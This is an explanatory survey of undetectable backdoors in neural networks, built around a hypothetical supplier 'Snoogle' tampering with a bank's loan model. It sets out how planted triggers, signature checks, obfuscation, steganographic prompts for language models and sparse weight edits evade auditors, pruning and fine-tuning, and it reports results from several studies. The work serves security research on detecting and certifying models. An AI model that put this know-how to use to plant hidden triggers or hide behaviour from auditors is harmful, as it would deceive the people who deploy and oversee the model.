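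The triggered input is $x + \lambda\nu$. If $x$ and $\nu$ are roughly at right angles, the variance of $g_i\cdot(x+\lambda\nu)$ is about $1 + \lambda^2(1+\theta)$. With $\theta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 2.5$, the variance is about 10.4, and the average feature rises from 0.4 to about 1.3, well above any sensible threshold. This backdoor can turn a rejection into an approval, which is what Snoogle's customers want, but not the reverse.

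The condition in the paper is $\lambda > 1/\theta$. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, the change is always longer than the application, and it is "slight" only in that it affects few entries.

### Sparse PCA and planted cliques

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most. The auditor here must solve sparse PCA, which means deciding whether a set of Gaussian vectors has extra variance along some unknown direction with few nonzero entries. Ordinary PCA can miss this extra variance because even purely random data vary more in some directions than in others. In a purely random matrix with as many rows as columns, the measured variance ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 4, so a true variance of 1.5 along one direction does not stand out.

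The evidence that sparse PCA is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Among $n$ people, a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. In the planted version, somebody then picks $k$ people and makes them all friends with each other, forming a clique. With 10,000 people, the largest clique arising by chance has about 20 members, so finding a clique of 50 would be conclusive evidence of planting. No known polynomial-time method works when $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. A friendship graph can be converted into vectors in which a planted clique becomes a sparse direction with extra variance. An efficient test for sparse PCA would therefore find cliques too.

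Goldwasser and colleagues state the result as ordinary computational undetectability, which allows an auditor only a negligible advantage. But an auditor can get a larger advantage just by summing the squares of all the weights. The expected sum is $md$ for an honest network and $md + \theta m$ for a tampered one, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2md}$. With $m = d = 10{,}000$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the expected sum shifts by 5,000 and the standard deviation is about 14,000, which gives the auditor an advantage of roughly 0.14.

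In general this advantage is proportional to $\theta\sqrt{m/d}$. Snoogle can make it tend to zero by letting $\theta$ shrink as the network grows, or by using fewer features relative to the number of inputs. But the advantage shrinks only as a power of $d$, so it never becomes negligible in the cryptographic sense. Making $\theta$ negligible would not help, because the trigger has to be longer than $1/\theta$. Planted clique has the same weakness, because anyone can count the graph's edges, and the extra edges from the clique give an advantage of order $k^2/n$.

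A very sparse key is also easier to find here. If $\nu$ has five equal nonzero entries and $\theta = 0.5$, the weights in those five columns have variance 1.1 instead of 1. With 10,000 rows, an auditor can measure a column's variance to within about 0.014, so all five columns stand out. With 100 nonzero entries, the variance is only 1.005, too small a difference for the auditor to detect this way. The paper allows any $k$ that is a power of $d$ below $\sqrt d$, but for smaller values Snoogle would have to reduce $\theta$ and accept a longer trigger. The construction is only a sketch, and Goldwasser and colleagues say they did not try to optimise it.

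### Two implementations

The 2022 paper came without code. van Harskamp (2025), in *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, built both backdoors for a toy task, deciding whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. To draw pancake rows quickly, he took ordinary Gaussian rows and shifted each one along the secret direction to the nearest layer. These are his average accuracies over ten runs with 2,000 inputs each:

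| | Fourier network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 99.36% | 54.62% |
| Backdoored model | 99.31% | 52.83% |
| Backdoored model, key added | 6.62% | 45.30% |
| Backdoored model, random noise added | 50.19% | 43.38% |

The Fourier backdoor clearly works, since adding the key makes a nearly perfect classifier wrong more than 93% of the time. The ReLU results are inconclusive, because the honest network's accuracy is close to that of guessing and random noise does more damage than the key. The poor accuracy is a little surprising, because with many features, their average is roughly the length of the input divided by 2.5, and a threshold on length ought to separate the inside of a circle around the origin from the outside. The circle may have been centered elsewhere, or the network may have had too few features.

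This task says nothing about undetectability, since anyone could plot two-dimensional rows and see the layers.

Collins and colleagues (September 2026) implemented only the Fourier version but studied it in more detail, using only the Python libraries numpy and scipy. Their main model had 64 inputs, 1,200 features, 6,000 training examples and a key with 10 nonzero entries. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key flipped 86.9% of predictions, and a random fake key flipped 48.9%.

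According to the theorem, the key should flip every prediction. The measured rate was lower because the software that chose the settings allowed the products $g_i\cdot s$ to be as much as 0.1 away from a half-integer, which can shift a cosine by 36 degrees. Tightening this tolerance to 0.001, or about a third of a degree, raised the flip rate to 99.8%, while the fake key stayed at chance. Across ten settings with up to 128 inputs and up to 40 nonzero key entries, the tighter tolerance raised the flip rate from between 74% and 96% to at least 99.9%.

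In the experiments, doubling the number of features from 1,200 to 2,400 at the loose tolerance raised the flip rate from 84% to 96%. The proof suggests that wider networks should need a tighter tolerance, because its bound on the total error grows with the number of features. But the errors of different features probably cancel to a large extent, which the worst-case bound doesn't account for.

A tighter tolerance makes the rows harder to draw by trial and error. With keys of 32 or more entries, trial and error would have taken 10 to 100 million attempts to draw 1,200 rows. Collins and colleagues instead used a direct formula to pick a layer and then a point within it, so they never had to discard a draw.

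They also ran six statistical comparisons between backdoored and clean models, three on the weights and three on the outputs. None found a significant difference, and the results did not get worse as the key became less sparse. But these tests had little chance of finding the backdoor. Two of the three weight tests check whether the values look Gaussian, which they do in almost every direction. The third checks for directions with too much variance, but pancake rows have the usual variance in every direction.

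Collins and colleagues compared two clean models to check that their tests were sensitive enough, and again found no difference. This shows that the tests do not raise false alarms, but checking their sensitivity would require a flaw that they should detect. Collins and colleagues warn that their sizes have no known cryptographic meaning, and they did not try an auditor who adapts queries to earlier answers. Nor did they test whether the backdoor survives further training, a question that Goldwasser and colleagues had left open for both random-feature constructions.

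A bank could also detect the backdoor without examining the model. Every use of the key adds the same vector, so a bank that keeps customers' earlier applications could notice the same change in many unrelated files.

### Undetectable does not mean exclusive

The fake key in these experiments flipped 49% of predictions, so an outsider with a copy of the model can try random vectors of the same length. If the attempts are roughly independent, at least one of ten will flip a given prediction about 99.9% of the time. Bogdanov and colleagues, crediting Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn, make a stronger objection. The Continuous LWE backdoor has a strength below 1, which means outsiders can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides.

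The key's length suggests why. In an honest Fourier network, the average correlation between the features of two inputs at distance $r$ is $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$. This is 0.6 at a distance of 0.16, but only 0.007 at 0.5 and about $3\times10^{-9}$ at 1. Beyond a distance of about 0.5, the classifier's answer is nearly unrelated to its answer at the starting point. But the key has length $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3, even when it has only ten nonzero entries, because the proof needs $\gamma$ to be that large. An outsider should therefore get about the same 50% success from random vectors of length 0.5, less than a tenth as long as the key. Following the slope of the weighted sum should give an even shorter vector.

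In the ReLU network, outsiders can raise the average feature without searching for a direction. The average depends mostly on the length of the input, so adding any vector of length 2.5 at right angles to $x$ raises it from 0.4 to about 1.1, compared with 1.3 for the key. With as many features as inputs, an outsider can run ordinary PCA on the weights to find a direction with a measured variance near 4, and adding 2.5 units in that direction raises the average to about 2.0. PCA doesn't reveal the key's direction because chance produces directions with more variance, which also work better for the attack.

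A backdoored model can be indistinguishable from an honest one without giving the key holder any power that others lack. If an efficient attack finds adversarial examples in honest models, it must work almost equally well on undetectably backdoored ones. Anyone can check whether the attack has succeeded, so a noticeably lower success rate on backdoored models would reveal the backdoor. An undetectable backdoor can therefore give exclusive power only if honest models are already hard for outsiders to attack. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this condition holds for collisions, which outsiders cannot efficiently find in honest matrices.

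Snoogle's key still has some practical value because it works on nearly every application at the first attempt, without a copy of the model or any test queries. A loan applicant who gets one try and has never seen the model would be willing to pay for that. But the definition of backdoor strength assumes that the outsider has the model, and anyone at the bank with access to the model could offer the same service with smaller changes to each application.

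### What this means for certifying robustness

A robustness certificate guarantees that no change up to a certain size will alter a classifier's decision on a given input. Suppose an ideal training procedure produces classifiers that are robust to all changes up to size $r$, and that this procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor with a key of length at most $r$. Then every input to the backdoored classifier has an adversarial example within distance $r$.

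An efficient certifier that receives a finished classifier and never issues a false certificate has to refuse every backdoored classifier. It also has to refuse nearly every honest one, because otherwise its answers could be used to tell the two apart. The honest classifiers are robust, but no efficient certifier of this kind can confirm it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the argument applies to any future robust training procedure that can be backdoored in this way.

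That last condition matters because the Fourier construction does not provide an example of such a procedure. If outsiders can easily find adversarial examples in honest Fourier networks, those networks are not robust at the relevant distance, and a certifier is right to reject them. Goldwasser and colleagues note that their backdoor also works when a robust method trains the output weights. But such a method protects against small changes in the features, while the key completely reverses every feature. They also cite evidence that networks with random layers are somewhat resistant to adversarial attacks, but this does not guarantee robustness at the distance of the key.

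Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor applies to every training procedure, including a perfectly robust one. It therefore rules out certifiers that only query the model, but a certifier that reads the weights may detect the added check. The random-feature constructions leave open whether any training procedure both produces truly robust classifiers and has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

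The argument also does not rule out certificates for input changes smaller than the key. A certifier can calculate from the weights how quickly the output can change with the input and guarantee, for example, that no change below 0.001 will flip a particular decision. This guarantee holds whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. Certifying larger changes would require information that the finished model does not contain, such as proof that the numbers used in training were actually drawn at random.

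## Adding a hidden signature check to a model

An adversary who can change a model's architecture and write its weights directly does not need to tamper with random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor for this adversary that works on any classifier and lets the key holder force any output. The adversary leaves the trained classifier unchanged and adds a second component beside it, which checks every input for a secret mark and overrides the classifier's answer if the mark is there.

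### A checksum as a first attempt

The simplest mark is a checksum. Suppose the input is a list of $d$ numbers. Snoogle divides the positions into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit $v_i$ for each group. An input passes if every group with $v_i = 1$ contains an odd number of non-negative entries and every group with $v_i = 0$ contains an even number. If the input fails, a selector at the end of the network returns the classifier's answer. If it passes, the selector returns the sign of one entry that Snoogle chose in advance.

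Take six entries in two groups of three, with secret bits 1 and 0:

$$(0.4,\ -1.2,\ 0.3\ \mid\ -0.7,\ 0.9,\ -0.1).$$

This input fails because the left group has two non-negative entries and the right group has one. Changing $0.4$ to $-0.4$ and $-0.1$ to $0.1$ makes it pass. In general, Snoogle has to flip at most $n+1$ signs, one for each group and one more to set the output. No entry changes in magnitude, and if Snoogle flips entries that are close to zero, the total change is small.

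An input chosen without knowledge of the secret bits passes the checksum with probability $2^{-n}$. With $n = 128$, a bank that sends a billion queries has a chance of about $3\times10^{-30}$ of activating the backdoor, and every other query gets the original classifier's answer. The checksum is therefore already enough to hide the backdoor from a bank that can only query the model.

But anyone who reads the weights learns the groups and the secret bits, and can then make triggers as easily as Snoogle can. All triggered inputs satisfy the same $n$ equations about odd and even counts, so even a customer who can't read the weights can work out the equations with linear algebra after collecting somewhat more than $d$ varied triggered inputs.

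### Replacing the checksum with a signature

Goldwasser and colleagues solve the copying problem by replacing the checksum with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the signer generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The signer uses the signing key to turn a message into a signature, a string of $n$ bits that depends on the whole message. Anyone with the verification key can check whether the signature is valid for that message. The scheme is secure if nobody without the signing key can efficiently produce a new valid message-signature pair, even after seeing signatures on many messages they chose. Such schemes exist if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The existence of one-way functions is one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

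Snoogle treats each application as three parts, $x = (w, y, \sigma)$. Here $w$ is the content, $y$ is a single bit, and $\sigma$ is a block of $n$ bits where a signature could go. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The verification key is part of the model, and the signing key is the backdoor key. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets $y = 0$, signs $(w, 0)$ and writes the signature into the last block. The content $w$ stays the same, and at most $n+1$ bits change.

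Suppose a tester found an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ disagree. That input would have to contain a valid signature, because the two models agree everywhere else. The tester has never received a signature from Snoogle, so it must have forged one. Access to the rest of the model wouldn't have made forging easier, because a forger with only the verification key could build the backdoored model and run the tester on it. An efficient tester would therefore break the signature scheme.

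This argument also proves that even a tester who has all the weights and can see the check can't find an input that passes it, which is a stronger property than black-box undetectability. The backdoor has no measurable effect on accuracy, since practically no ordinary application contains a valid signature by chance.

Unlike the keys of the random-feature backdoors, the signing key can give its holder an ability that no one else has, because it works just as well on a classifier for which outsiders can't find adversarial examples.

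The signature has to fit into the input, which is a problem for the loan form. A common signature takes 512 bits, while the last four digits of a loan amount carry only about 13. A forger could guess a 13-bit signature in a few thousand attempts. The attack is more plausible if the bank's model reads scanned documents or photographs, where the least significant bits of the pixels can hold a full signature.

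### Why customers cannot copy it

Snoogle's signature for one application is invalid for any other, because the signed message includes the content $w$. If a customer copies the signature into his neighbour's application, the classifier gives its ordinary answer.

Goldwasser and colleagues define non-replicability by comparing a customer with an outsider. The outsider has only the backdoored model. The customer has the model and can also send Snoogle as many applications as he likes and receive the triggered versions. Each tries to produce two inputs that are close together but get different answers from the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient customer, some efficient outsider succeeds almost as often. The definition has to be comparative because the original classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, which either of them could find without Snoogle's help.

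The proof shows how an outsider can get the same result without buying triggered applications from Snoogle. The outsider generates a new pair of signature keys, replaces Snoogle's verification key in the model with the new one, and runs the customer's procedure on this altered model. Whenever the procedure calls for a triggered application from Snoogle, the outsider signs one with the new signing key. The resulting pair of applications can't contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. The model's two answers must therefore differ because of the original classifier, so the same pair also works on Snoogle's model.

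The definition is meant to stop a customer from submitting a trigger he bought, but it has a small gap. It bars purchased triggers only from second place in the pair, so a customer could put a purchased trigger first and his own original application second, and this would count as a new adversarial example. The definition should bar purchased triggers from both places, and the proof works with this change.

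The signature scheme also has to be strongly unforgeable. In some schemes, anyone can turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. With such a scheme, a customer could make new triggers from old ones, but only for applications that Snoogle had already signed.

### Surviving further training

A cautious bank might train the model further on its own data, hoping to destroy any backdoor. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. The bank can't produce a valid signature, so the check rejects every input in its data. If the check ends in a ReLU or a threshold, a small change to one of its weights doesn't alter the rejection, so the gradient for that weight is zero. The extra training then changes the classifier but leaves Snoogle's check unchanged.

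Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to whole networks. They place three copies of a network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing a single weight can affect only one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero for every weight, and gradient descent changes nothing, whichever measure of error the bank applies to the outputs. The new network is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

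This general result is less useful to Snoogle than it sounds. The proof assumes units that output only 0 or 1, and their gradient is zero almost everywhere even without the copies. A model that doesn't learn at all would also make the bank suspicious after a single training run. Snoogle would be safer freezing only the signature check, because honestly trained ReLU networks also often contain some units that never activate on the data.

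A zero gradient also doesn't protect the signature check from every kind of processing. Many training programs use weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each step regardless of the error. The theorem doesn't cover this, or pruning, in which the bank deletes weights that seem to do nothing on its data. A signature check that rejects every input in that data would be an obvious candidate for deletion.

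### What the weights give away

Honest training doesn't produce a signature-verification circuit. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) notes that the check remains explicit in the weights and is easy to find by inspection. An auditor who finds it can remove it and keep the original classifier.

Snoogle can at least make the check less conspicuous. Verifying a signature normally takes a long sequence of operations, which would need a deep network. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by extending the signature to include a complete record of its own verification. The network then only has to check that each step in the record follows from the previous ones, and it can check all the steps at once. This takes a fixed number of layers, however long the verification is, but Snoogle has to change more bits of the input to fit the longer signature.

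Four layers are enough to check certain signatures based on lattice problems, and these layers look more like part of an ordinary network. The check can run alongside any classifier with at least four layers without making the model deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues think such a network would look more natural to an auditor, but they have no proof that it is undetectable.

They also considered scrambling the whole model with cryptographic obfuscation. They thought this might make the backdoor harder to remove, but that obfuscation's guarantees were too weak to provide white-box undetectability.

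### Hiding the check with obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) obtains a white-box result from obfuscation, but changes what counts as an honest model. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which others have used to prove limits on what defenders can do.

An obfuscator rewrites a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates as another circuit that gives the same output on every input. It is an indistinguishability obfuscator if, for any two circuits of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

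One way to do this would be to replace every circuit with the first one, in some fixed order, that computes the same function, but finding that circuit would take far too long. Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001, and in 2021 Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to build an obfuscator that runs in polynomial time, under well-studied hardness assumptions.

The iO guarantee doesn't apply directly to a signature backdoor, because the honest and backdoored circuits give different answers on triggered inputs and so compute different functions. Kalavasis and colleagues get around this with a pseudorandom generator, a function $G$ that stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random ones.

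Snoogle draws a secret seed $s^*$ and stores only the value $r = G(s^*)$ in the circuit. The leading digits of the input form the content $u$, and the trailing digits hold a candidate seed $p$ and a candidate signature $\sigma$. If $C$ is the honest circuit and $c$ is the output that Snoogle wants, the backdoored circuit computes

$$\tilde C(u,p,\sigma) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } G(p) = r \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature on } u,\\ C(u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

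Now suppose that $r$ were a truly random string instead. With $\lambda = 128$, there are only $2^{128}$ seeds but $2^{256}$ possible values of $r$. The probability that any seed at all produces a random $r$ is therefore at most $2^{-128}$. The check would almost certainly be impossible to pass, and the circuit would compute exactly the same function as the honest one. The proof uses this imaginary circuit as a stepping stone:

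1. Start with the obfuscated honest circuit.
2. Replace it with an obfuscated circuit that contains the check and a truly random $r$. Both compute the same function, so iO guarantees that no efficient test notices the change.
3. Replace the random $r$ with $G(s^*)$. An efficient test that noticed this change could also tell the generator's output from random bits.

The circuit in the last step has a working backdoor, and no efficient test can tell it from the honest circuit in the first.

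Undetectability requires a puzzle that is hard when drawn at random, and the generator provides one. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why Snoogle can't replace the generator with a logical formula whose solution activates the backdoor. No known efficient algorithm can decide for every formula whether a solution exists, but the particular formula Snoogle picks may still be easy.

With the generator alone, the backdoor would be easy to copy, because every trigger contains the same seed $s^*$. The signature prevents this by tying each trigger to its content, as in the original construction.

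### From networks to circuits and back

A neural network works with real numbers, while iO works with circuits. The full procedure therefore has five steps:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Convert it into a circuit that reads each input number to a fixed number of binary places.
3. Insert the check. An honest supplier skips this step.
4. Obfuscate the circuit.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

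The conversions introduce rounding errors, which Snoogle can make as small as it likes by using more binary places, provided the network's output can't change too quickly with its input. For any $\epsilon > 0$, Snoogle can choose the settings so that a trigger changes no input number by more than $\epsilon$ and the output is within $\epsilon$ of the target.

If an application has 20 numerical fields, each stored to 64 binary places, the last 32 places of each field provide 640 bits in total, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Storing the seed and signature there would change each field by at most $2^{-32}$ of its range, about one part in four billion. But the bank would have to accept fields with that many digits, and an income in whole euros has too few.

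Unlike in the random-feature constructions, Snoogle doesn't need to influence the training at all, since the procedure can start from a finished network.

### Honest suppliers would have to obfuscate too

The proof compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated network. If the bank ordered an ordinary trained network, the auditor will immediately notice that the bank received something else. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Learning and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, built the obfuscation into the definition of undetectability. The later version explicitly assumes that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks, and adds "Obfuscated" to the title.

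Goldwasser and colleagues had already raised this objection to an obfuscated model designed by Moitra, Mossel and Sandon, which fits its training data perfectly and mislabels nearly everything else. They said that such a program doesn't look like the output of any natural training algorithm, so it isn't undetectable in their sense. The obfuscated loan classifier isn't undetectable in that sense either, for the same reason.

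Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest suppliers have reasons to obfuscate. Weights can reveal a company's methods and even parts of its training data, and obfuscation is an established way to protect software. This is a reasonable motive, but a supplier could also keep the model secret by running it on its own servers and answering queries. The bank can learn very little from the weights of an obfuscated network, so it could make it a rule to refuse such models.

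Honest suppliers would also have to add enough idle gates to their circuits to match the size of a circuit with a hidden check, because iO only covers circuits of equal size.

The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Eggen and colleagues describe the method as mainly theoretical and note that nobody has demonstrated it on a real architecture. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, performs nearly two billion multiplications for one standard-sized image. At ordinary precision, each multiplication takes thousands of gates, so the circuit would have trillions of gates before obfuscation. The theorem guarantees that the obfuscator runs in polynomial time, but that puts little practical limit on the running time for a circuit of that size.

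### Backdoors in language models

Text has no trailing digits to hide a seed in, so for language models Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the key holder has some way to hide a message inside an innocent-looking one (steganography). In their example, certain words in the prompt each carry one bit, with the normal spelling standing for 0 and a common typo for 1. When the hidden message is the right seed, the network switches from its honest language model to a second, malicious one.

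This is only an illustration and would be a clumsy trigger in practice. A random 128-bit seed would require about 64 typos in a single prompt, and a spell-checker would remove them. The language-model version also omits the signature, so anyone who sees a triggered prompt and knows the encoding can reuse its seed.

In *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues instead build cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Eggen and colleagues explain that Draguns's team uses compiled modules, in which a program calculates the weights from a description of the desired computation, without training. The honest models don't need obfuscation.

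The resulting backdoor is unelicitable, meaning no polynomial-time adversary can make the model show the hidden behaviour, even with access to all the weights. Developers often test language models by searching for prompts that produce harmful answers. Some of these searches use the weights to work out which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to such an answer. No efficient search, with or without the weights, can trigger an unelicitable backdoor.

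An auditor who notices something unusual in the weights, such as an unexplained module, can detect the backdoor and reject the model without knowing any trigger. Eggen and colleagues point out that the transformer construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability. The same is true of Goldwasser and colleagues' signature check.

### A signature check beside an image classifier

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra built a working signature backdoor for image classifiers in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025). They tested their main model, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and on ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes. They hide a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, where people can't see them. A decoder extracts both, and a separate verifier checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the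 program swaps the score of the predicted class with that of a wrong class.

The experiments used two signature schemes, Ed25519 and Dilithium2. Ed25519 signatures are 64 bytes long. Dilithium2 is designed to resist quantum computers, but its signatures are 2,420 bytes long, too long to hide in a CIFAR-10 picture, which has only 3,072 colour values. The table gives the accuracy on pictures with a hidden signature.

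| | Clean model | Backdoored model, signature in the wrong place | Backdoored model, valid trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ed25519 | 92.29% | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet, Ed25519 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |
| ImageNet, Dilithium2 | 80.11% | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The backdoor is therefore very reliable when the picture arrives intact, but moving the signature by one pixel deactivates it. The attack assumes that the program receives the raw image, because resizing or compressing a picture would normally scramble the bits that the backdoor checks.

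Ngo and colleagues say their triggers are non-replicable, but the implementation they describe seems to lose this property. The signed message consists of the picture's true label and a text chosen by the attacker, but not the picture itself. Anyone who obtains one triggered picture could copy the pixels that hold the message and signature into another picture, and the signature would still be valid. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction prevents this because its signature covers the rest of the input.

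The check also takes time. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The ratio was lower for larger networks, and the researchers expect parallel decoding to reduce it further. Black-box undetectability covers only a model's answers, so a bank that timed its queries could become suspicious without inspecting the model. An auditor who receives the program doesn't need to study the weights to find the check, because the decoder and verifier are separate blocks of code next to the network.

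### Using the check to protect a model

Ngo and colleagues also use the signature check for the benefit of a model's owner, in three ways.

The watermark helps an owner prove that a suspicious online service is running a stolen copy of the owner's model. The owner takes 100 pictures of handwritten digits, assigns each a label calculated from a secret key, and signs the pictures. The watermarked models returned the assigned label for every signed picture. When the pictures were unsigned, the CIFAR-10 model returned the assigned label for 14% of them and the ImageNet model for none. Fine-tuning the classifier doesn't weaken the watermark, because the verifier is separate. But the watermark doesn't stop a competitor from training a new model on the old one's answers.

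The check can also restrict access. A user who supplies the right key gets normal accuracy, 92.26% on CIFAR-10 and 80.11% on ImageNet. With a wrong key, accuracy falls to 9.91% and 0.09%, about the same as guessing. In this implementation, users send their secret signing key to the system, which signs a picture for them. This gives up one of the main benefits of digital signatures, which normally let people prove who they are without revealing their key.

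To trace leaks, the owner gives every user a slightly different copy of the model. All copies use the same 100 test pictures, but each assigns them its own secret labels. In a simulation with 100 users, every copy matched its own labels perfectly. Copies matched another user's labels 10.04% of the time on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.10% for ImageNet, and the highest match rates were 23% and 2%, respectively. The owner could therefore tell whose copy had leaked.

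All three uses depend on the check staying in place. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that they require strict black-box access, but the thief in their watermarking scenario steals the model files, through malware or with an insider's help. The thief can then delete the verifier, just as an auditor could remove Snoogle's.

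## Rewriting the weights of a pretrained image classifier

An auditor can find a signature check because honest models don't contain one. An adversary who only changes the weights of a finished model leaves its architecture as it was, so there is no added part to find. The adversary can then upload the edited model to a repository open to anyone, such as Hugging Face.

### Early weight edits

In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin adjusted some of a network's weights by hand so that a small pattern in the image would lead, layer by layer, to the output they wanted. They didn't need the training data. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time on every dataset and model they tried, and accuracy fell by less than 3%. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), Zehavi and colleagues used simple weight changes to make a network err only on specific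 people, whose own faces act as the trigger.

Researchers have also built defences that look for traces of backdoors in the weights. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests 12 attacks against 17 defences. Most of the attacks work through the training data or process, but one, DFBA, edits the weights directly and routes the trigger through a single neuron in nearly every layer. On CIFAR-10, every attack failed against at least one defence that prunes or retrains the weights. DFBA's success rate fell from 100% to an average of 5% under four pruning methods. This is probably because a few neurons in a backdoored model react far more strongly to the trigger than the rest, so a defender can remove them.

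Xu and colleagues then designed an attack called Grond that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. After every round of training, it finds unusually sensitive neurons and resets their weights to the layer's average. Its success rate still averaged 92% after the four pruning methods and 93% after five fine-tuning methods. These results cover only known defences, and a new one could still catch Grond.

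In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) present Sparse Backdoor, an attack designed to evade every efficient detector.

### A sparse signal under Gaussian noise

Sparse Backdoor edits only the fully connected layers that follow the network's encoder, the part that turns an image into a list of features. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. ResNet-18 has one such layer, which takes 512 features and has a column of 512 weights for each class. A class's score is the dot product of its column with the features.

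The attacker picks a secret direction $s$, a vector of length 1 with only $k$ nonzero entries, where $k$ is about the square root of the number of features $d$. The attacker then replaces each column $w_j$ with

$$\tilde w_j = w_j + \eta_j + \xi_j\,s.$$

Here $\eta_j$ is a vector of independent Gaussian entries, each with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi_j$ is a single Gaussian number with variance $\sigma^2$. The last term is the backdoor signal, and the noise $\eta_j$ is added to hide it.

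The trigger is a fixed pattern that the attacker adds to any image, changing no pixel by more than 24 of its 255 brightness levels. The attacker optimises it so that the features move by about $\beta s$ for some positive $\beta$. The score for class $j$ then changes by

$$\beta\,(w_j\cdot s + \eta_j\cdot s + \xi_j).$$

The first two terms should be small, so the change is mostly $\beta\xi_j$. The attacker gives the largest coefficient to the target class. With ten classes, the largest random coefficient averages about $1.54\sigma$ and the second largest about $1.00\sigma$, so the trigger raises the target's score by about $0.54\beta\sigma$ more than any other class's. The features of ordinary images should barely overlap with $s$, so their scores should hardly change.

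If the network has several fully connected layers, the attacker edits some columns in each. The neurons with the largest positive coefficients pass the signal on, and together they define the secret direction for the next layer.

The backdoor is replicable, because the pattern is the same for every image.

### The reduction from Sparse PCA

The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model that has the noise but not the signal, so that its columns are $w_j + \eta_j$. Subtracting the original column and dividing by $\tau$ leaves samples from one of two distributions:

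$$N(0, I)\quad\text{or}\quad N(0, I + \theta\,ss^{\top}),\qquad \theta = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Telling these two distributions apart is the Sparse PCA problem, which also underlies Goldwasser and colleagues' ReLU backdoor. To find out which distribution ten vectors came from, someone could multiply them by $\tau$, add them to the ten columns of a clean classifier and run a backdoor detector on the result. The detector would receive exactly the reference model if the vectors were pure noise and exactly the backdoored model otherwise, so an efficient detector would solve Sparse PCA.

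The theorem requires $\theta$ to be small compared with $k\sqrt{\ln d/t}$, where $t$ is the number of edited columns. A detector's advantage then tends to zero as the layer gets wider. As with the ReLU backdoor, though, it need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

The argument is less complete when the attack spans several layers. In the real attack, the coefficients in one layer determine the secret direction in the next, whereas the Sparse PCA samples have a direction that doesn't depend on an earlier layer. Choudhary and colleagues answer that no efficient algorithm could recover the direction from the earlier layer, but a detector might exploit the connection between the layers without recovering it.

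All the experiments also use two refinements that fit the proof's assumptions poorly. The first makes $s$ sparse only after a rotation of the coordinates. The proof treats this rotation as public, but the attacker builds it from the directions in which the trigger moves the features most. Knowing those directions could narrow the search for $s$. The second gives the most negative coefficients to the classes most likely to compete with the target. This makes the coefficients depend on the original weights, although the reduction assumes they are independent.

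### How well Sparse Backdoor works

Choudhary and colleagues tested three architectures: a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). They used the datasets CIFAR-10, SVHN (house-number digits) and GTSRB (43 kinds of traffic sign). Attack success is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class. The last column gives this share after the defender trains the fully connected layers for 20 rounds on a few hundred clean images. All values are percentages averaged over ten runs.

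| Dataset and model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with noise only | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 90.9 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
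| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
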